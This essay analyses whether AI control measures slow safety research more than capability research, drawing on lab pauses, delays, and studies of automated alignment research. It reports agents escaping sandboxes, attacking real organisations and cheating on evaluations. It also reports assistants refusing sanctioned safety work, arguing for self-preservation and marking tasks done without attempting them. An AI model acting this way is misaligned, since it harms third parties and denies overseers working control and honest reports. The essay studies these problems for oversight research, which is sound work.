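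In some recent models, AI progress depends almost entirely on computing power. The LessWrong post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of the computing power for research and development would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. It uses a version of a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Human and AI labour contribute to research in this model, but computing power for experiments matters much more. That weighting is partly based on the opinions of AI researchers, collected in a poll, and the model doesn't test those opinions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes experimental computing power the only input to better algorithms. Under that assumption, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can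 complete. The paper calls the assumption contestable, and a model without labour can't show what happens when agents slow down.

Other evidence suggests that labour matters more. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses a simple economic model in which 1% more labour produces about 0.8% more research output. By that estimate, a 30% cut in labour would reduce output by about 25%. The paper also finds that improvements in chips have been the main driver of AI progress. The two findings are compatible because an input with a smaller effect per percentage point can still drive most of the growth if it grows much faster.

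METR's assessment of Anthropic is more recent and more direct. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI. Taken at face value, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, or 40% slower than it was. AI labour could not have helped this much if chips had been the only constraint on progress.

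But the same assessment offers some support for the view that computing power limits progress. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, while the company's models improved only twice as fast. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, but one would expect such a gap if something other than labour held the work back. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months, though it changed its mind several times and isn't confident. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

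On balance, agents' work still seems to speed up capability research, but with strongly diminishing returns. If so, moderately delaying agents' work would slow capability research, but by much less than it slows the agents.

Barring agents from some tasks could slow research much more than delaying their work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the share of research tasks that AI can do separately from the amount of AI work available for them. A ban on certain tasks lowers the share, while a delay lowers the amount. Suppose agents can do 80% of the tasks and supply 100 times as much work as the human researchers. In Tadepalli's formula, halving the agents' speed lowers research output by about 24%, but barring them from a quarter of their tasks lowers it by about 72%, because people have to do those tasks instead and their slower work limits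 overall progress. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so the losses would probably be smaller in a field limited by compute. Even so, a rule that keeps agents off the production cluster could delay a large run far more than a rule that makes them wait for approval.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The nearest real case is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and the security around the weights. The Straits Times reports that no incident prompted the decision and that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

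Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic used the time to set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. The company also began to assess whether major algorithmic advances were safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei expected this to offset some, but by no means all, of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

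Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, reports that the group's modelling found the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, assuming research and development continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The group expects a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capability research, if the company keeps the wait in place as AI takes over more of the research.

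A six-week delay to a training run can shrink to a few days, partly because a run that starts later can use better algorithms and more chips. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* points out that when budgets are growing and algorithms are improving, developers who want the best model by a certain date may do better to start later. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better pretraining algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to a third each year, and that improvements across the whole development process cut it to a tenth. If a 90-day run starts six weeks late and benefits fully from that progress, it needs only about 79 days at the slower rate or 69 at the faster one. This recovers 11 to 21 of the 42 lost days, before counting any growth in the number of chips. Moving staff out of pretraining would reduce this gain.

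During the delay, the company's existing models can also keep helping with research, and the company can train them further or use the idle chips for experiments. The forecast is about when dangerous capabilities arrive, not when this model is released. If those capabilities are several improvements away, the company has time to catch up.

Models of this kind may understate how much is lost when a training run is postponed. The LessWrong post on computing cuts criticises the usual practice of multiplying all the computing power a company has ever used for training by the efficiency of its current algorithms. This treats a new algorithm as if it also improved the models the company has already trained. In reality, the company has to use computing power for new training to benefit from the algorithm, which it can't do while the run is postponed.

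Outsiders also can't check that the delay happened as described. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Though otherwise scathing, the piece accepts that there was some delay, because the company's October share prospectus had already disclosed one of "more than a month" and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Amodei considers six weeks substantial, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. This is compatible with the forecast, because a company can fall behind its rivals in the short run without much effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

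A control measure that delayed a large training run by six weeks might do little to slow capability research if smaller experiments continued. But most control measures would affect those experiments too. If a company requires approval for its agents' commands on all jobs, it slows both the small-scale capability research that would have made up for the lost time and small safety experiments. To favour safety research, the rule would have to slow capability experiments without slowing safety experiments that look similar, and the size of a job is a poor way to tell them apart.

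## Do restrictions weigh more on safety research?

The access a project needs may be a better guide than its size to how much restrictions slow it. Safety researchers often study the models that companies most want to contain, and restricting such a model can stop their research altogether. In most capability research, if a rule keeps an agent off the cluster, a person or a weaker model can do its work, and the company loses time. But a safety researcher who wants to know whether a new model can break into a computer network has to test that model. A rule that stops the model from attacking anything ends the experiment, so in the slowdown formula *k* is infinite for that part of the project.

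Capability researchers study models too, since they have to measure whether a new version is better than the old one. But in most of their tests, the model writes code or solves problems, which it can do inside a sandbox.

### What the research needs

Interpretability researchers need access to a model's weights. To switch off part of a model and see what changes, they have to reach its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), which a request-and-answer interface doesn't show. If a company denies the weights only to AI agents, people can still do the experiments, but they lose the time that agents would have saved. The work stops if the company also denies the weights to most people.

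Anthropic took a small step in that direction in spring 2026. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company cut the number of human and software accounts that could access its model weights or customer data at any time. It reported no effect on interpretability. Researchers could presumably still request access when they needed it, but would have to wait.

Some capability research needs the weights as well. Post-training changes them, so a rule that kept agents away from weights would restrict it at least as much as interpretability. The rule would have little effect on most training efficiency research, because an engineer can usually time chip code on random numbers just as well as on a trained model. Whether the rule favours capability research therefore depends on the kind of capability research.

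Shutting out interpretability researchers could also weaken the control measures. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's new monitoring system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every piece of text it produces, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Building those detectors and checking that they work on the model they will monitor is hard without access to that model's internal activity.

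Tests of dangerous capabilities depend more on realistic conditions than on access to model weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for skills that include cyberattacks. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI says it deliberately gives the models access to the open internet and turns off some of their safety filters. Anthropic also gives cyber testers models with reduced safeguards, because the filters on its released models block the behaviour the testers want to measure.

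Without such conditions, a test may finish on time and give the wrong answer. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a test gives a lower bound on ability, because a model that completes a task has shown that it can. But a model that fails inside a tight sandbox may lack the skill, or it may only have lacked a tool. The slowdown formula counts only time, so it leaves out this loss of accuracy.

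Unrealistic tests probably hinder capability researchers less than safety researchers. If a saved copy of the web makes a browsing test easier or harder, it does so for both the old model and the new one, so the comparison between them remains largely valid. Researchers testing for dangerous capabilities often need to measure a model's absolute level of ability to tell whether it has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards.

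Studies of misbehaviour have a different problem, because they resemble what control measures are meant to stop. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while working as agents. An agent helping with such a study would have to write scenarios about fraud and read many transcripts of it, and a monitor could easily mistake this work for an attack. Restrictions can also cut off the behaviour that a researcher wants to see. In summer 2026 Anthropic built a classifier for its test environments that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That is sensible in a test of hacking skill, but it prevents researchers from seeing what the model would have done next.

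Simulation avoids some of this. Anthropic deliberately trained a large, Opus-class model on 80 of its own training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. It then tested the model in scenarios where another AI model made up the result of every action. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside companies, and tampered with its own reward. Because every result was simulated, nothing real was at risk, and a ban on internet access would not have hindered the study. But the researchers needed a large model they could retrain and the company's own training environments, which an outsider could not have supplied.

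Investigating a real incident takes still more access. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems, and it later searched 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. To find out why the models acted as they did, Anthropic's researchers are rerunning them with small changes to the environment and inspecting their internal activity, which requires access to the same models that were involved in the incidents.

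### What stopped in 2026, and for how long

AI companies and AISI tightened their restrictions several times in the second half of 2026, which burdened both capability and safety research. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a software service used for training and then restored it with many more restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

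Safety work seems to have fared better than capability work in this case. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. When OpenAI then decided that Astra needed more secure environments, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs had to wait, and the company moved safety and alignment work to them first.

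OpenAI's new monitoring also uses computing power continuously, which the company estimates at roughly 20% of what it takes to run the monitored models. A uniform overhead would slow capability and safety research about equally if both relied equally on such models. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially across training and evaluation, but doesn't say which of them has more.

Anthropic's restrictions began with evaluations. In late July it stopped outside partners' cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. Both were running again by 31 August, so neither pause lasted much more than five weeks. The tests now take more preparation, little of which is needed for an ordinary coding benchmark. The sandbox has no internet access by default, and testers must check that it is sealed before every evaluation. They are also supposed to confirm that each task is solvable and to have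 the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision.

But Anthropic restricted training at the same time. It paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review on 31 August, when the internal cyber tests had already resumed. So at least some training work was held up for longer than the tests.

AISI had the longest known interruption to testing. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and found that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had acted against real people and organisations. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its evaluation activity around 1 October, about nine weeks after the discovery. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and remaining work. Some research on misbehaviour evidently continued in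 simulation, since AISI reported on 28 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training found a way to the live internet. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and inference for its most advanced models on 1 October, 11 days later. Nobody could run these models without inference, so the pause must have stopped most evaluations of them as well as their training. Meanwhile, OpenAI expanded its security research by setting teams of agents, powered by its models with the strongest hacking skills, to look for holes in its research environments. It has since reserved substantial computing power to do this continuously. The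 restriction therefore favoured security research over nearly everything else during those 11 days.

Since then, OpenAI has trained its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The company considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The exceptions probably include some of the tests that AISI used to run on the open internet. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will also review outside testers' requests for internet access, which could make those testers wait again.

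Anthropic's October restriction was broader and had no end date. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company had already cut off live internet access for some evaluations and extended this to all internal ones on 9 October. Claude models had interacted with real websites in unintended ways. One of them, working through example tasks on randomly chosen pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the cut-off will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others.

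A company's capability researchers also use its internal evaluations to check whether a new model browses the web better than the last one. Anthropic has not published a list of the evaluations it dropped. If most of them measured browsing or search, capability research may have lost as much as safety research did.

These cases cannot show whether restrictions slow safety research or capability research more, mainly because each restriction was applied where an incident had happened. Cyber tests are unusually likely to produce incidents because they reward persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, testers run them many thousands of times, and the models being tested have reduced safeguards. All four cases Anthropic found in its transcript search came from tests built by one outside partner. When OpenAI had an incident in training, it stopped training. A company that restricted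 its agents before anything had gone wrong might distribute the restrictions quite differently. Anthropic's later delay to pretraining, which did not follow an incident, affected capability research.

Nobody has reported comparable losses for safety and capability research. OpenAI's figures on computing power cover reinforcement learning and don't separate safety from capability work. Anthropic and AISI give dates for their pauses but not the number of projects that finished late. AISI does no capability research, so its nine-week pause can't be compared with a delay to capability work there. Pauses of the same length can also affect projects differently. Eleven days matter much more to a test that has to finish before a model's release than to a study with no deadline.

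### Assistants that refuse safety work

Safety researchers can also lose an agent's help because the agent won't do the work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 as research assistants, mainly to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

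The researchers simulated a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working inside an AI company. Another model played the user and made up the tools' output. In every scenario, the assistant had to improve, change or monitor an AI model's behaviour, and it had chances to do the job badly on purpose. The researchers varied the research goal, the method (such as writing training data or choosing a monitor), whether the model to be changed was the assistant itself, and whether the assistant worked with a user or alone.

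In one group of scenarios, the assistant's goal was relevant to safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or less prone to report people to the authorities when nothing was wrong. In the other group, the goal was ordinary, such as improving a model's mathematics or reducing its errors in using tools.

None of the four models sabotaged the work, as far as the researchers could tell. An automated judge flagged a few attempts, but every one that people checked was a false alarm. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, and they refused safety-relevant tasks much more often than ordinary ones. Opus 4.1 refused far less, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. The refusal rate was no different overall when the assistant would be changing itself.

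The models sometimes objected to the aim, for example by arguing that self-preservation is valid in some circumstances. Other reasons they gave were that an AI system should not take part in its own training and that a change to a production model needed proper human approval. When they worked alone, they often marked a task as complete without attempting it, though a few automatic reminders sometimes led them to do it. A researcher who left such an agent running overnight could find that it had done nothing.

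This also happened twice in the researchers' own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format text describing the scenarios, on the grounds that the research involved deception. It also refused to edit transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use. It agreed after a researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, but the early Opus 4.5 still refused.

A refusal of this kind comes from the model's training and is not a control measure. The company hasn't forbidden anything, so it can't fix the problem by granting permission. But the refusals deprive safety researchers of the same kind of help that a restriction would. Training can also hinder capability research instead, as when Anthropic made its 2026 models less effective on requests to develop frontier language models.

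The study probably exaggerates the problem for safety research as a whole. The researchers chose the safety-relevant goals after seeing earlier versions of two of the models react oddly, so they were looking at topics where refusals were likely. Other safety work, such as fixing a bug in an interpretability tool, might not trigger any. There was also a smaller bias in the other direction. The model that played the user sometimes turned a harmless task into an objectionable one, as when it changed a task about mathematics into one about teaching models to solve pupils' homework for them. This raised refusals of ordinary research and made the gap look smaller.

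The assistants may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that possibility in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the early Opus 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but Souly and colleagues could read the reasoning of only the Anthropic models, so this is weaker evidence that GPT-5 did not suspect a test. Limited access again made a safety result harder to interpret but did not delay it.

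How much a refusal delays a project depends on who does the refused work. Suppose agents account for half of a safety project's time and refuse a tenth of their share, and a person takes ten times as long to do the refused work. Then *k* is 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, and the project takes 1.45 times as long. If another company's model does the refused work just as fast, the delay is close to zero. Researchers in 2025 could have used GPT-5 for much of this work, unless their employer barred outside models for security reasons.

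### Can small open models stand in?

Small open models are already good enough for many safety experiments, and they avoid most of these access problems. A researcher can record such a model's activations, retrain it or remove its safeguards without asking anyone, and an agent that misbehaves while doing the work can misuse only a weak model. Some research is about open models themselves. In October 2026, AISI published a study of whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data works as a safeguard for open-weight protein models. It did work, but further training might undo the safeguard.

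Substituting open models can reduce the slowdown a lot, even when they cover only part of a project. Suppose, for illustration, that agents account for half of an interpretability project's time, and a rule on weights makes their work on the newest model take five times as long. If everything they do needs that model, the project takes three times as long. If only 30% of their work needs it, *k* falls to 0.7 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 and the project takes 1.6 times as long. Open models would have to cover 80% of the agents' work to bring this down to 1.4 times, the figure for the capability project in the first section's example.

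How far research on smaller or simpler models can go depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Methods carry over best, though not reliably. In the automated research described earlier, the method against deception carried over to a larger model, but the result on weak supervisors did not do so cleanly. Braun's team had similar trouble moving from toy models to real ones. A safety team would therefore want to check at least its final result on the model the company intends to use.

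Open models are less useful for finding out how dangerous a particular new model is. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A tester can use an open model to build and debug a test and roughly estimate the scores. But the company wants to know what its new model can do, and an open model that is even four months behind will lack the abilities that are new. A model small enough to run on a few chips would probably be even further behind.

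Findings about misbehaviour seem to transfer least well from one model to another. In AISI's refusal study, two versions of Opus from the same company behaved very differently. Letting the models reason first slightly reduced refusals by the early Opus 4.5 and had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's experiment with cheating gives clearer evidence, because the model misbehaved less in the same simulations before the extra training, and the two versions differed only in what they had learned, not in size. An open model from another developer has also been trained differently. Researchers can use it to show that a kind of misbehaviour is possible and to develop ways of detecting it, but not to determine how often a company's own model will do the same.

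Safety projects that rely on open models will therefore tend to need the newest model near the end, when the researchers check whether their method works on it. Most of the work could continue under a restriction on access, but the restriction would delay the result that the company needs before it releases the model. If the company releases the model without waiting for that result, the safety team may have a method that works on open models but no evidence that it works on the model people are using.

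## Does the difficulty of checking safety research raise the cost?

A safety team with all the access it needs still has to decide whether to believe what its agents produce. If the agents run on an untrusted model, the company may want somebody to review every result before anyone relies on it. How much control slows the work then depends on how hard the results are to review. If an agent writes faster training code, a quick timing test shows whether it is faster, which is most of what a reviewer needs to know. Somebody also has to read the code to make sure that it does nothing else, but a weaker model can probably do much of that. No such test exists for an argument that a model is safe, so a reviewer has to read it, look for gaps and decide whether the evidence supports it.

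### What the extra review costs

Companies review research anyway, so only the additional review counts towards the usefulness lost to control. An untrusted model's work needs a stricter check than a trusted colleague's. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives the example of a manager whose review can catch an employee's honest mistakes but not mistakes the employee wants to hide. A model working against its developer could also do research badly on purpose. This threatens safety research most, because poor safety work is the hardest to recognise.

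The table uses illustrative hours to show how the extra review might affect three projects. Here *a* is the share of a project's time spent on the agents' work and the usual check of it, and *k* is how many times longer that part takes with the stricter check.

| Output | Agent's hours | Usual check | Stricter check | k | a | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster training code | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.8 | 1.09 |
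| Interpretability experiment | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Part of a safety argument | 4 | 8 | 20 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The safety argument needs 20 times as much review as the training code, but the safety project is delayed only about 20% more. One reason is that agents do less of the work on it. The other is that the argument would have needed eight hours of review even if the company trusted its model completely.

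That usual check may need to be long. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Honest errors are enough if reviewers can't spot them. So part of the checking time that control seems to add is an ordinary part of doing safety research with AI, and dropping the control measure wouldn't remove it.

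### Carlsmith's three grades of research

Carlsmith sorts research by how well people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is "number-go-up" work, where the main question is whether some precise measurement improved. Capability research includes a lot of this work, and some safety research is of this kind too, such as reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks or flatters its user.

Ordinary experimental science is harder to evaluate. Reviewers ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the explanation fits the data and what else it predicts. They can't answer these questions with a single score, but scientists have a good record of settling them through further experiments. Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is this kind of science. For example, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave more generally, and anyone who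 doubts this can check by training another model. Carlsmith thinks alignment research has an advantage over neuroscience and biology, because researchers can inspect and alter an AI model directly and run experiments at computer speed.

Conceptual research is the hardest kind to evaluate. It deals with questions that no experiment or proof can settle by the time people need an answer, so they can only think and argue about them. Conceptual safety research includes working out how AI might become dangerous, criticising approaches that nobody can test yet, and combining evidence into a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). Carlsmith compares conceptual research to philosophy and some political debates, where people disagree persistently. Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on which checks are available, not on how original the idea is. Einstein's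 theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't qualify because physicists could test its predictions.

When a company has to review an untrusted model's work, these grades differ in who or what does the checking. A program can check a score. A reviewer can check an experiment by repeating the decisive part, which takes computing power and some of the reviewer's time. Checking a conceptual argument takes an expert's time, and more time may not settle whether the argument is right. Two experts can spend a week on a safety case and still disagree, leaving the company to decide whether to act on work it couldn't confirm.

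Carlsmith is not certain that conceptual work will be harder to automate in practice. Conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments, and Carlsmith already found the models of early 2025 better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. Automated experiments could also make conceptual work easier to check. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach those results. If they can, the same technique might help people judge safety research that they couldn't evaluate alone. A control measure that slows such experiments would delay tools that could make later reviews easier.

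### The same problem in capability research

Capability researchers also have to choose between experiments, interpret strange results and make long-term plans, and no score measures all of this work. Carlsmith argues that poor evaluation will therefore slow parts of capability research too. Models already cheat on the kind of coding tasks that capability research relies on. A model that helps plan the development of more advanced AI might also tell its developers what they want to hear, and the plan would fail. Because these problems cost companies money, Carlsmith expects them to work hard on better checks, which safety researchers could also use.

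Carlsmith thinks this reassurance has limits. When a capability project goes wrong, the training run fails and the company tries again, but the company might discover a flaw in a safety case only after the model has done serious harm. This difference affects how much control measures slow research, because a company can review much of its capability research lightly and let later experiments expose the mistakes. It still has to carefully review code that runs on its main cluster and data used to train its next model, since these could do harm even if the project met its goal.

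Better checks may also come too late. Companies might automate capability research long before they learn to evaluate sciences that are harder to measure. Or they might train models on scored tasks until the skill carries over to unscored tasks, but this could require much more powerful models, which are more likely to be dangerous.

### Ten safety problems with a score

Agents can already do some safety research that has a clear score. In the August 2026 study mentioned earlier, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten alignment failures in small open models. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped making progress. An agent chose a method, described it in a short paper and submitted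 the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate evaluator then tested the model and shared the score with all five agents.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

For each failure, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their results on three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on only one. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The table shows the best result for each failure.

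| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Makes statements under pressure that contradict its own beliefs | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that somebody has disguised | 67% |
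| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions for an advantage it doesn't need | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
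| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations used as a final test.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, had each published on at least one of the ten, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues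 don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs where the agents chose their own direction.

How much control measures slow research depends more on how much review a score can save than on how the agents compare with humans. The agents proposed about 1,600 methods. If a person needed four hours to check each one, the review would take 6,400 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. With a reliable score, the person could check only the ten best-scoring methods, which would take 40 hours.

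The study didn't show that trusted monitoring could do the rest of the checking. Its monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so a company that distrusted the agents would have to distrust the monitors too. The company could have people approve the code, but at half an hour per method this would take 800 hours. It would take less time to let the agents work in a sandbox and review only the code that leaves it. A sandbox is practical here because the models the agents study are small and open.

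Chen and colleagues report that a later scan of the agents' work found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). Most of these agents had tested the same model again, hoping for a luckier score, and no cheating attempt became the reported method for a failure. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is little evidence about a model that is trying hard to avoid it.

A weaker model can sometimes do this work too. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full training. Sonnet 5 could only write training data, and the test covered only the ten failures, so the result doesn't show that it could replace Anthropic's whole process.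 But a company that restricted its newest model could probably still give scored safety tasks to an older one it trusted more.

### Judging proposals without a score

The results are much weaker when models have to judge which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety experiments and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it with a partner and could change their scores. The resulting test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who reported strong confidence had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and the model has to pick the higher-scored one.

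The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77% of the time. No other model did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Letting Fable 5 reason more raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%, but did not reliably help the other models tested this way.

With only 92 pairs, guessing can easily produce a score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so even Fable 5's lead over chance is narrow. Part of its weakness may be easy to fix. It was right 69% of the time when the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs where both answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite being instructed not to. Removing the question raised accuracy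 on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

The human figure needs even more care because it describes only the clearest cases. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't help, and overall agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68%, only for judgements that researchers had discussed and held with strong confidence. It rose further when a large difference in scores was also required. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but more came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what mattered.

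A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models had not. A co-author accepted that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their judgements. Another commenter thought both sides had too few resources, because each researcher spent only about ten minutes on a proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and apparently couldn't search the web.

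Reviewing 135 proposals took about 90 hours of researchers' time, even at ten minutes per review, and most of the judgements were too unreliable to use. This is a bad sign for control measures that require people to approve an untrusted model's choice of research. Trusted monitoring by a weaker model would not help much either, as long as the strongest models do little better than chance. Finished work may be easier to judge than a proposal because it comes with data. A safety case has data too, but the reviewer still has to judge whether a method that worked in a test will work in real use, and the researchers disagreed on this kind of question.

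Models do far better on capability research that has a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well they choose and interpret experiments on eight tasks typical of AI development, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt.

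These two tests differ in feedback as well as subject, so they don't show that models have good judgement about capability research and poor judgement about safety. In *TasteVal* the model runs an experiment, sees the result and tries again, while in *TASTE* it has to judge a proposal without any results. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* (2025) asked older models to predict how influential capability papers would be, also without running anything, and they too did poorly. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a study in which models predicted which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark, and sometimes beat human experts. Feedback and a clear definition of success seem to matter more than whether the subject is safety. Safety research is at a disadvantage because more of its important questions lack both, which fits the lower feedback ratings it received in the forecast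 discussed earlier.

### Which safety tasks avoid the cost?

A reliable score removes most of the work of checking a safety task. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) suggests that people could give such tasks even to AIs they don't trust, because anyone can measure the result. Its examples include making models resist jailbreaks, improving the training of small models, and auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. An auditing game is easy to score because the first team knows what the flaw is.

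These tasks stay easy to check only if the agents can't influence the score. Chen and colleagues used a separate evaluator and kept the unseen benchmark where the agents couldn't reach it. They also tested every benchmark thoroughly before using it. People have to do this work in advance, but can then use the same benchmark to check hundreds of results. They will need to repeat some of it as models improve and the old tests become too easy.

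Experimental safety research without a score avoids part of the slowdown from checking. If an agent reports that switching off some part of a small model stops it from lying, a reviewer can switch off that part and see whether the lying stops. Repeating the experiment on the company's newest model takes more computing power and requires access that control measures often restrict. Explaining why the lying stopped and deciding whether the experiment was worth doing both take judgement. Reviewers may also struggle to find the decisive step in a long project. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three cases at the organisation Arcadia Impact, calls for better tools to inspect such work and to decide whether its output is useful.

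Control measures slow conceptual work too. Somebody has to decide which dangers to measure, whether a benchmark captures them and whether a technique will keep working on more capable models. Benchmarks also don't test for failures that nobody has noticed yet. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so even a task with a clear score could take a long time to check. Chen and colleagues worry that this delay will make alignment improve more slowly than capability. Their own agents could try hundreds of ideas only because each training run took half an hour.

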